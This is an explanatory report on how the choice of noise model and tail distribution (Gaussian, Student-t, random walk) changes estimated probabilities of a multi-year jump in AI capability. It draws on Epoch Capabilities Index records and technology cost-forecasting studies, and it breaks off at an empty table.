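# How tail assumptions change the estimated odds of a multi-year AI progress jump

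## What a multi-year jump is and how its probability is calculated

A multi-year jump in AI progress is a single advance, typically the release of one new model, that raises a measure of AI capability as much as several years of earlier progress would have. One way to estimate its probability is to treat past progress as a steady trend plus noise. The forecaster fits the trend, fits a probability distribution to the noise, and calculates how often that distribution would produce a jump worth five, ten or twenty years of progress. The answer depends on the distribution's tail, which covers rare, extreme values for which there is little or no past data.

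AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps in years. It examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, will arrive abruptly. It defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past trends. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. For example, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in computer chess in 2007.

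People who debate whether AI will advance suddenly or smoothly want to know this probability because much of their planning depends on it. According to AI Impacts, it arguably takes a large discontinuity for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, or for a single deployment of AI to matter far more than any other. If large jumps are very unlikely, preparing for those outcomes is less urgent. Smooth progress also gives developers and governments a chance to learn from each model before a much stronger one arrives. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years were rare in the history of other technologies. It was not persuaded that AI is more prone to large discontinuities than those technologies, but it left the question open.

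Progress can accelerate without a jump. If AI systems took over AI research and each new model improved on the last by slightly more, or arrived slightly sooner, ten years of progress at the old rate could go by in one year without any single step standing out. AI Impacts likewise says that a feedback loop of self-improving AI would not strictly be a discontinuity. So a low probability of a jump doesn't mean that progress will be slow.

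### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a jump in years requires a scale for comparing models from different years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single number. A single benchmark is not enough, because each is informative only for a while. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The index depends on models tested on two or more benchmarks, whose scores link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones.

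Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. Each AI model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and scores flatten out near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. The fit doesn't determine a unique scale, because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet,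 an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, not a score of 160 by itself. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Dividing a gain by the yearly rate of progress converts it to years. The result doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary unit, because stretching the scale would multiply the gain and the yearly rate by the same factor.

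The scores are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new test results can change an old model's score even if the model itself hasn't changed. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.25 points in an earlier Epoch AI fit and 147.06 in the September 2026 table. GPT-5 is an anchor fixed at 150, so the gap between the two models shrank from 5.75 points to 2.94. Other revisions have been smaller. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September table.

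Reducing capability to one number also loses information, as Ho and colleagues concede. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra has a general score of 166, but scores 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering. A leap confined to one field would raise the general index only slightly. If a leap spanned all fields, it could be too large for the index to measure. Once a model scores close to 100% on every available benchmark, its scores would look the same whether it was slightly or vastly better than the hardest test requires. The index could then give only a minimum size for the jump until someone built harder tests.

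### Thirteen records, twelve steps

All the calculations below use one dataset, which Epoch AI drew from the index on 1 September 2026. It contains 13 records among reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. A record is a model that scored strictly higher at release than every earlier model in its series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this rule "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release). A step is the gain from one record to the next. The last two columns below are this report's own calculations.

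| Record | Developer | Release date | ECI | Step (points) | Step (years of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | – | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 0.17 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
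| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 0.22 |
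| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Epoch AI's straight-line fit through these records rises from 137.30 points on the first date to 161.95 on the last, a gain of 24.65 points in 1.74 years, or about 14.2 points a year. The trend for older, non-reasoning models was slower, at about 6 points a year. The rate of 14.2 is the baseline trend here, meaning the rate of past progress used to convert index points into years.

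A J-year jump is defined here as a single step at least as large as J years of progress at the baseline rate. Five years of progress is about 71 points, ten years is 142 and twenty years is 284. This definition counts the whole step, whereas AI Impacts would count only the part that exceeds the extrapolated trend. A new record comes about every seven or eight weeks, and the trend rises about two points in that time, so the two definitions hardly differ for jumps of this size.

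These thresholds are large compared with past gains on the index. The best model's score rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A five-year jump would be 71 points, about twice that gain, in one release. Another comparison uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the index was launched, Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Nobody knows whether that relation would hold for such a large jump, but if it did, 71 points would mean about fourteen doublings, a factor of more than 16,000.

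The largest step in the sample, from o1-mini to o1, was worth about 0.43 years, or five months, of progress. The five-year threshold is nearly 12 times as large, and the twenty-year threshold is 47 times as large. Every probability calculated from these data is therefore an extrapolation well beyond the observed range.

The sample leaves out one large step. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off gain as well as a faster trend, but the series begins with o1-mini, so it excludes the step up to that model. That step was 6.64 points above the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 points. It would be the largest in the table, but at the baseline rate it equals less than half a year of progress.

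The sample also excludes the current frontier models. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places by November 2026. Adding those scores to the September table would combine different fits of the index, which can distort a step by more than the step's own size, as happened with o3.

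### From a threshold to a probability

The calculation has four parts:

1. Choose a baseline trend r, in index points per year.
2. Convert the jump from years to points: the threshold is T = J × r.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the noise, the irregular part of progress.
4. Read off the tail, meaning the probability that a value drawn from that distribution reaches T.

The first two parts are simple arithmetic once someone has picked a baseline. The other two require some terms, starting with probability density. Of the twelve steps, three are below 1 point, two are between 1 and 2, five are between 2 and 3, one is between 3 and 4, and one is just above 6. A bar chart of those counts would show a hump around 2 points and a single bar far to the right. A probability density is a smooth curve that idealises such a chart, scaled so that the area under it equals 1. The probability that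 a new observation falls between two values is the area under the curve between them, not the height of the curve.

The tail probability is the area to the right of a threshold. In symbols, if X is the size of the next step and f is its density, then

p = P(X ≥ T) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from T to infinity.

Counting can check the curve at a low threshold. Two of the twelve steps exceeded 3 points, so a sensible curve should have about 17% of its area to the right of 3. None of the twelve exceeded 71 points, but one would expect that whether the true probability were one in a hundred or one in a trillion, so the estimate at that threshold comes from the formula for the curve.

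The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values scatter around their average. Computing it means squaring each value's distance from the average, averaging those squares and taking the square root. The twelve steps have an average of 2.15 points and an SD of about 1.5, so a step of 71 points would lie about 45 SDs above the average. The probability of such a step depends on the distribution, because two distributions with the same average and SD can have very different tails.

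One example is the exponential distribution, which is about the simplest description of quantities that are always positive and usually small. Its only parameter is the average m, and its tail probability is P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x/m). With m = 2.15, the probability is 25% for steps above 3 points and 6% for steps above 6. The observed shares are 17% and 8%, a tolerable match for so few data points. For the five-year threshold, the same formula gives e^−33, or about 5 in a quadrillion (5 × 10^−15).

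That figure is very unreliable. With only twelve values, the estimated average step could easily be too low by a fifth. Raising it by that much makes the probability more than 200 times larger but barely changes the fit to the observed steps. The choice of an exponential curve was also arbitrary. Small differences in the assumptions about ordinary steps produce huge differences in the estimated probability of a step twelve times larger than any on record.

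### From one record to one year

The probability p refers to a single record. Most people who ask about jumps want to know the chance of at least one within a year, and that depends on how often records arrive. If a year brings n records and each has the same probability p of being a J-year jump, independently of the others, then the chance that none of them is one equals (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one is therefore

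P(year) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The sample has 12 new records in the 1.74 years after o1-mini, so n is about 6.9 per year. A probability of 1% per record becomes 6.7% per year, and 0.1% per record becomes 0.69% per year. For small p, P(year) ≈ n × p. Over longer periods, n grows in proportion. Ten years at the same pace would produce 69 records, so 0.1% per record would become 6.7% over the decade.

The value of n depends a little on the period counted and on which model variants get a score. The count runs from the first record to the last, which Claude Fable 5 set in June. No model beat it in the twelve weeks before the data date of 1 September, and including those weeks lowers n to 6.1. Without o3-pro, which scored only 0.45 points higher than o3, the sample would have one fewer record, and a single step of 2.94 points would replace two smaller ones.

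Independence is a stronger assumption, because one breakthrough may open the way to another, and large steps would then come in clusters. For the same p per record, clustering lowers the chance that a given year contains at least one jump, because more of the jumps share a year. These effects are small compared with the uncertainty in p. Lowering n from 6.9 to 6.1 lowers the yearly probability of a rare jump by about 12%, while a modest change to the average step in the exponential example changed it by a factor of more than 200.

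## How the noise around the trend is measured

Whether 71 points is an extreme step depends on how irregular progress normally is. Measuring that irregularity requires an assumption about what happens after a surprising result. If a new AI model scores 3 points above the trend, later models may fall back to the old trend line, or they may build on the gain and stay 3 points higher than they otherwise would. Forecasters have a standard model of noise for each case, and the two lead to different estimates of how rare a jump is.

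### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

In the fixed-line model, points scatter around a straight line:

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t).

Here y(t) is the score at time t, a is the starting level, b is the rate of progress and e(t) is the residual, the point's distance from the line. Each residual is an independent random draw, so a shock affects only one point.

In a random walk with drift, each period starts from wherever the last one ended:

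y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average gain per period, and n(t) is a random shock. Adding up the periods from the start gives

y(t) = y(0) + μ·t + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t).

Every past shock stays in the sum. If the shocks are independent and each has a standard deviation of K, their sum after t periods has a standard deviation of K√t. The typical distance from the original trend line is therefore five times as large after 25 periods as after one.

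In the fixed-line model, a five-year jump is a single score at least 71 points above the line. The next model would probably score near the line again, well below the record, and new records would resume after about five years, when the line reached that level. In the random walk, a five-year jump is a gain of at least 71 points in one period, and progress continues from the new level at the old rate. The random walk's jump is closer to what people usually mean by a breakthrough, since developers who find a better method can keep using it. Measurement errors don't carry over in this way, because overrating one model doesn't raise the next model's score. Real data can contain both kinds of noise.

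### The thirteen records under each model

The noise estimates below use the scores and fitted line from Epoch AI's table. The residuals run from 2.15 points below the line (GPT-5 Pro) to 1.64 points above it (o1), and their squares sum to 14.7. Dividing that sum by 11 (13 records minus the line's two parameters) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation (SD) of 1.16 points. The trend therefore rises about 61 SDs in five years.

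Epoch AI uses fixed-line noise for its own prediction intervals. It refits the line to each of 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter of the records around each line. The resulting 90% interval for a new record is 8.0 points wide on 9 June 2026 and 10.1 points on 1 January 2027. It widens slowly because the scatter around a fixed line doesn't build up with time. The extra width comes mostly from uncertainty about the line.

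For the random walk, the noise is the SD of the twelve steps, which is 1.54 points and gives the earlier figure of about 45 SDs. This is lower than 61 mainly because each step contains the noise of two records, the one it starts from and the one it reaches. If residuals are independent, the difference between two of them has an SD of √2 × 1.16, or about 1.6 points, close to the observed 1.54.

The size of the steps therefore can't show which model is right, but their order offers some evidence. If the points scatter around a fixed line, an unusually high point makes the step before it large and the step after it small, so neighbouring steps should have a correlation of about −0.5 once the trend is subtracted. In a random walk with independent shocks, the correlation should be zero. These twelve steps have a correlation of about −0.56, with a standard error of roughly 0.3. That modestly favours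 the fixed line, but measurement error on top of a random walk would produce the same pattern.

Measurement error could well be large enough to explain the small wobbles around the trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, which is wider than the largest step in the series. Neighbouring models probably share much of this uncertainty, because the records lie closer to the trend line than they would if errors of that size were independent. So the small wobbles look like noise that fades, but this is only weak evidence that a real gain of 71 points would fade too.

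### What a list of records leaves out

Steps between records are never negative, because the series leaves out any model that scores below the record standing at its release. About a hundred reasoning models in the September table were left out for this reason, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06 points and Claude Opus 5 at 161.59, both from July 2026. They would be downward steps in a series of all major releases, but here they only lengthen the wait for the next record. A Gaussian distribution with the mean and SD of the twelve steps would nevertheless give negative steps a probability of 8%.

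Keeping only records also selects for luck, because a model is more likely to set a record when its noise is positive. In *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) calculated how often records occur when independent noise scatters around a rising line. Without a trend, the nth observation is a record with probability 1/n for any continuous noise distribution, because each of the n observations is equally likely to be the highest. With a rising trend, the probability levels off above zero if the noise has a finite mean.

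The share of observations that set records depends on both the speed of progress and the noise around the trend. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape with a roughly exponential upper tail, the share is 1 − e^−c, where c is the rise per observation in units of the noise's scale. A rise of 0.1 units makes about 10% of observations records, and a rise of 1 unit makes 63%. Franke and colleagues found that a given trend has less effect when the noise is more widely spread. In their simulations with several other distributions, a record was less likely immediately after another record.

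*Record statistics for biased random walks, with an application to financial data* (2011) shows that a small upward drift raises the record rate of a Gaussian random walk too, so frequent records are not enough to identify the right noise model.

The time between records also varies, from 16 to 104 days, so gains of similar size can be above or below the trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.96 points over o1 in 104 days, compared with about 4.0 expected from the trend. The next record, o3, gained 2.43 points in 16 days, compared with 0.6 expected.

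A random walk in calendar time accounts for the varying gaps between steps. If shocks accumulate evenly, a longer gap brings a larger average gain and a larger SD, which grows with the square root of the gap. Fitting this model to the twelve steps gives a noise SD of about 4.6 points over a year. Over the average gap of 53 days, the SD is about 1.75 points, so a 71-point step would be about 39 SDs above the mean.

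When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had accelerated, it adjusted for irregular release dates because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. It drew straight lines between record scores and used the value on each day. It also tried carrying the best score forward from day to day, and using only the main numbered releases of three developers. It found an acceleration with every method. However, straight lines would be a poor choice for measuring jumps, because they spread each step over weeks and so remove the sudden changes.

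### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Twelve steps are too few to test a model of noise thoroughly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, got far more data by pooling the cost histories of 53 technologies. They started with 66 and kept those whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the 53 are chemicals, and the rest include computer hardware, energy technologies, household goods and DNA sequencing.

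In the model, the natural logarithm of each technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, so equal percentage changes in cost are equal steps. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost typically falls by about 10% a year. Each technology has its own drift, μ, and noise, K, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in its log cost. The test assumes that all 53 technologies otherwise follow the same kind of random process.

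Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For each possible year, they estimated the drift and the noise from the previous five yearly changes, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Their formula for the expected error has two parts. Over τ years, τ new shocks accumulate, with a combined variance (the square of the SD) of K²τ. The drift is itself only an estimate from m yearly changes, so it has a variance of K²/m. Projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². The total is

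variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, the variance is 1.2K² after one year, 10K² after five years and 100K² after twenty. The typical error grows from about 1.1K after one year to 10K after twenty. Beyond five years, error in the estimated trend adds more variance than new shocks do. K is also an estimate, so the errors should follow a Student-t distribution rather than a Gaussian.

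The real errors grew with time in roughly the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed for autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. In the extended model, each yearly change is

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t − 1),

where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between consecutive yearly changes, and over long periods it nearly doubles the variance.

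The individual cost histories suggest less autocorrelation than 0.63. Their average θ was only about 0.25, but simulations with that value produced errors that were too small. Each estimate is unreliable because the series are short, but 0.63 may also compensate for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for trends that change. Some of the autocorrelation could also come from the data, since many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes its changes correlated.

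The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because many overlap and long series supply far more of them than short ones. Milk production, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of them. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight doesn't change the results qualitatively.

### Later tests of the method

An experience curve, also called Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, rather than each year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested a version in which random shocks to cost accumulate, using 51 of the 53 technologies. The usual alternative is to fit a fixed curve to the levels of cost and production. Its residuals generally had a larger variance than those from yearly changes,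 and statistical tests mostly found no stable relationship for costs to return to.

Lafond and colleagues again found that the forecast errors were compatible with the model, this time with an autocorrelation parameter of 0.19. Their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a simple time trend, even though the forecasts used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Production mostly grew at a steady exponential rate, so the production figures added little information beyond the date. The technologies came from published case studies rather than a representative sample, so the results may not hold for technology in general.

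*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the experience-curve version to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (devices that make hydrogen from water). For the first three, most later costs were within the 95% intervals of forecasts from earlier dates. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the data series was short and volatile. For comparison, Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made with energy-economy models, of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, while solar costs fell by 15% a year.

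Shocks can also fade slowly, which falls between the two models. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, used Farmer and Lafond's method for worldwide costs but needed a different one for differences between countries. They studied what a solar or wind farm costs apart from the panels or turbines, including installation and permits. A country that is unusually expensive tends to return to the world average over about five to seven years. Their equation is

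x(t + 1) = ρ·x(t) + noise,

where x is the country's distance from the average and ρ is the share of it that remains a year later. Setting ρ to 0 gives independent noise around a fixed line, and setting it to 1 gives a random walk. For solar, Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate ρ at about 0.85, and they suggest that countries catch up by learning from one another.

Something similar may happen in AI when one developer pulls ahead and others copy its methods. That would shrink the leader's advantage without undoing the progress. A record series tracks the best model from any developer, so it doesn't fall when rivals catch up.

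### Why the check for heavy tails says little about a single jump

Farmer and Lafond also considered whether extreme shocks are more common than a Gaussian distribution implies. They simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks, drawn from Student-t distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom. The heavy tails increased the average squared forecast error mostly at short horizons and barely changed it at long ones. Heavy tails therefore couldn't explain why the real errors were too large at every horizon, but autocorrelation could. They found little evidence of heavy tails in the forecast errors.

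This is a reasonable basis for ignoring heavy tails in a 20-year cost forecast. Such a forecast adds up 20 yearly shocks, and if the shocks have finite variance, their sum becomes more like a Gaussian as their number grows. A multi-year jump is a single shock, so no other shocks dilute it. It is therefore closer to the short-horizon forecasts, where heavy tails did make a difference in the simulations.

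The average squared error also measures rare events poorly. The 53 series contain only about 950 distinct yearly changes, so a ten-year jump with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would probably not appear in them.

### The ratio of trend to noise

The same data show why a five-year jump is far more extreme for some technologies than for others. Solar modules have a drift of 0.10 a year and noise of 0.15. Five years of progress in one year means a change of 0.50 in log cost, which is a price fall of 39%. An average year already brings 0.10, so the shock has to supply the remaining 0.40, which is 2.7 SDs. In general, if r is the yearly trend, J years of progress in one year lies

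(J − 1) × r / K

The formula gives a result in standard deviations (SDs) above the mean. The units cancel, so the technologies can be roughly compared with the AI index. The technology figures below come from Farmer and Lafond, and the last row uses the calendar-time noise of 4.6 points. DRAM is the main type of computer memory chip.

| Series | Trend per year | Noise per year (SD) | Trend ÷ noise | Five years of progress in one year | Ten years of progress in one year |
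|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 2.7 SDs | 6.0 SDs |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 4.0 SDs | 9.1 SDs |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 4.7 SDs | 10.7 SDs |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 8.3 SDs | 18.8 SDs |
| ECI records | 14.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 | 12 SDs | 28 SDs |

The ratio of trend to noise determines how far into the tail a multi-year jump lies. When progress is fast and steady, a year of trend is large compared with ordinary shocks, so a jump of several years requires an extraordinary shock. For transistors, five years of progress in one year would mean a 92% fall in price. About 950 yearly changes are enough to check a distribution out to roughly 3 standard deviations by counting observations. Only the five-year threshold for solar modules falls within that range, and only just.

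The last row is for a full year's gain, which could come from several releases. A single 71-point step in 53 days is more extreme, about 39 SDs in the same model, because less noise accumulates over the shorter period.

Faster technologies also tend to be noisier. Across the 53, Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ,

where μ is negative for falling costs. It accounts for 87% of the variation in K. They suggest that faster progress may involve riskier investments or may amplify fluctuations, but they don't test either explanation. The relation limits how extreme a jump can be for a typical technology. On the fitted line, the ratio of trend to noise never exceeds 1/0.76, or about 1.3, so five years of progress in one year is never more than 5.3 SDs above the mean. Transistors exceed that limit because their noise is 0.24, compared with the 0.40 that the relation predicts.

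The ECI records exceed it by much more. AI progress may really have been steadier than progress in most technologies, but 1.74 years is a short time to observe rare shocks, and an index of benchmark scores may behave differently from the logarithm of a cost. If the index had the noise typical of a fast-improving technology, its yearly SD would be about 11 points instead of 4.6, and five years of progress in one year would lie about 5 SDs above the mean instead of 12.

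## Gaussian and Student-t noise

A five-year jump lies about 45 SDs above the average of the twelve ECI steps. To turn that distance into a probability, a forecaster has to choose a distribution. The default is the Gaussian, or bell curve. The main alternative is the Student-t, a bell curve with heavier tails. A forecaster might use it for two unrelated reasons. Twelve data points give only a rough estimate of the SD, and large shocks may be more common than under a Gaussian.

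### The Gaussian tail

A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the density

f(x) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

Let z = (x − μ)/σ be the distance from the mean in SDs. The area beyond z has no simple exact formula, but a good approximation is available when z is large. Far out in the tail, the density falls by a factor of about e for every further 1/z of an SD, so the area is roughly the height of the curve at z multiplied by 1/z:

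P(Z ≥ z) ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)).

At 10 SDs, this approximation is only about 1% too high. Taking logarithms shows that the probability has roughly z²/4.6 zeros after the decimal point, plus a small correction. Because z is squared, the probability of a jump twice as large has about four times as many zeros.

With the unrounded trend of 14.18 points a year, the thresholds for five, ten and twenty years lie 44.7, 90.9 and 183.1 SDs above the average step. The probabilities per record are about 10^−437, 10^−1795 and 10^−7284.

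The same formula gives much less extreme results for noisier technologies. For solar modules in Farmer and Lafond's data, five years of progress in one year would be 2.7 SDs above the mean, with a probability of about 0.4%. For DRAM it would be 4.7 SDs above, with a probability of about 1 in a million, and for transistors 8.3 SDs, with a probability of about 4 in 10^17. On the same whole-year basis, the ECI records are at 12 SDs, with a probability of about 3 × 10^−35. The ratio of trend to noise is less than five times as high for the ECI records as for solar modules, but the probability is lower by a factor of about 10^32.

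### What a number like 10^−437 measures

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, blamed heavy losses at one of the bank's hedge funds on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that a Gaussian would produce a one-day loss of that size about once in 10^135 years. They wrote that investors could believe either that the bank was incredibly unlucky or that it was incompetent.

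The losses probably didn't follow the assumed Gaussian. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues this using Bayes' rule. A 10-SD move has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 under a Gaussian, compared with 1 in 203 under a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom and the same scale. Even someone who beforehand gave the heavier tail a one in ten billion chance of being right should switch to it after seeing one such move.

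The figure of 10^−437 assumes that the steps follow a Gaussian with an SD of 1.54. If a developer released a model 71 points above the record tomorrow, people would conclude that this assumption had been wrong, not that a 10^−437 coincidence had happened. The realistic chance of such a jump therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the assumption is to be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the event and A the proposition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

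P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of an event X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is optimistic for the chance of a flaw, because retraction rates in biomedical journals suggest that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. When the calculated probability is 10^−437, almost all of the total probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

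The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Rounding the threshold from 70.91 points to 71 makes the estimated probability of a five-year jump 13 times smaller. Raising the SD by a fifth, which is about the standard error of an SD estimated from twelve Gaussian values, changes the probability from 10^−437 to 10^−304. The choice of noise model matters even more. The random walk in calendar time gives about 10^−337 for an average gap between records, and independent noise around a fixed line gives about 10^−819.

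Particle physicists usually require 5 SDs, a probability of about 3 in 10 million, before they announce a discovery. According to *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), statisticians object that probability distributions rarely describe reality even that far out. Physicists often have good reason to expect event counts to follow a Poisson distribution, although this doesn't cover systematic errors in their instruments. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect the steps between AI models to be Gaussian.

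### When the SD is only an estimate

The Gaussian calculation treats 2.15 and 1.54 as the true mean and SD, but both are estimates from twelve steps. William Sealy Gosset, writing as "Student", worked out how to allow for the error in such estimates. The derivation still assumes that every step is an independent draw from one Gaussian, with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ.

1. From m past steps, the forecaster calculates the average x̄ and the sample SD, s.
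2. The next step, X, differs from x̄ for two reasons. X has its own variance, σ², and x̄ is an average of m draws, with variance σ²/m. The difference X − x̄ therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/m), and dividing it by σ√(1 + 1/m) gives a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and SD 1.
3. The forecaster doesn't know σ and has to use s. The quantity (m − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared standard Gaussians. The number is m − 1 because the deviations from x̄ must add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others.
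4. Putting s in place of σ gives t = (X − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m)). The unknown σ cancels. What remains is a standard Gaussian divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom, which is the definition of a Student-t with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors follow a Student-t for this reason, and Epoch AI builds its prediction intervals from Student-t distributions too.

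With m = 12, the factor √(1 + 1/m) is 1.041, which shortens the distance for a five-year jump only from 44.7 to 43.0. Switching from a Gaussian to a Student-t with 11 degrees of freedom matters far more. The probabilities become about 7 × 10^−14 for five years, 3 × 10^−17 for ten and 1 × 10^−20 for twenty. Most of the five-year probability comes from the possibility that the twelve steps were unusually uniform by chance, so that the measured SD is less than a tenth of the true SD.

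The correction already matters for a step the size of o1's. The other eleven steps average 1.80 points with an SD of 0.98, so o1's step of 6.03 points is 4.3 SDs above their mean. A Gaussian that treats that mean and SD as exact gives a step this large a probability of about 8 in a million, while the Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom gives about 1 in 1,000. Since o1's step is the largest of twelve, the chance of finding such an outlier somewhere in the set is about 1% under the Student-t, which is unusual but not astonishing.

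This kind of heavy tail comes from the forecaster's ignorance, so more data would shrink it. If the forecaster had a hundred steps with the same mean and SD, the probability of a five-year jump would fall from 7 × 10^−14 to about 10^−67.

### When the shocks themselves have heavy tails

The steps may also not be Gaussian at all. In that case a Student-t can describe the shocks directly, and its tail stays heavy however much data the forecaster collects. Its density is proportional to

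(1 + t²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. As ν grows, the curve approaches a Gaussian. For a fixed ν and a t far above √ν, the 1 inside the bracket no longer matters, so the density falls as t^−(ν + 1). The area beyond t then falls as t^−ν. The far tail is therefore a power law, and its exponent equals the degrees of freedom. Doubling the distance divides the probability by 2^ν, which is 8 for 3 degrees of freedom.

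A fair comparison with the Gaussian requires the same SD. A Student-t in its standard form has an SD of √(ν/(ν − 2)) if ν is above 2, and an infinite one otherwise. For 3 degrees of freedom the SD is √3, so the forecaster multiplies the distribution by 1.54/√3. At a distance of z SDs, the tail is then approximately

P ≈ 2 / (3πz³) ≈ 0.21 / z³.

Cubing 44.7 gives about 89,500, and the probability of a five-year jump is about 2.4 × 10^−6 per record. The table shows the results for several choices, all with the same twelve steps.

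| Noise | Five years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
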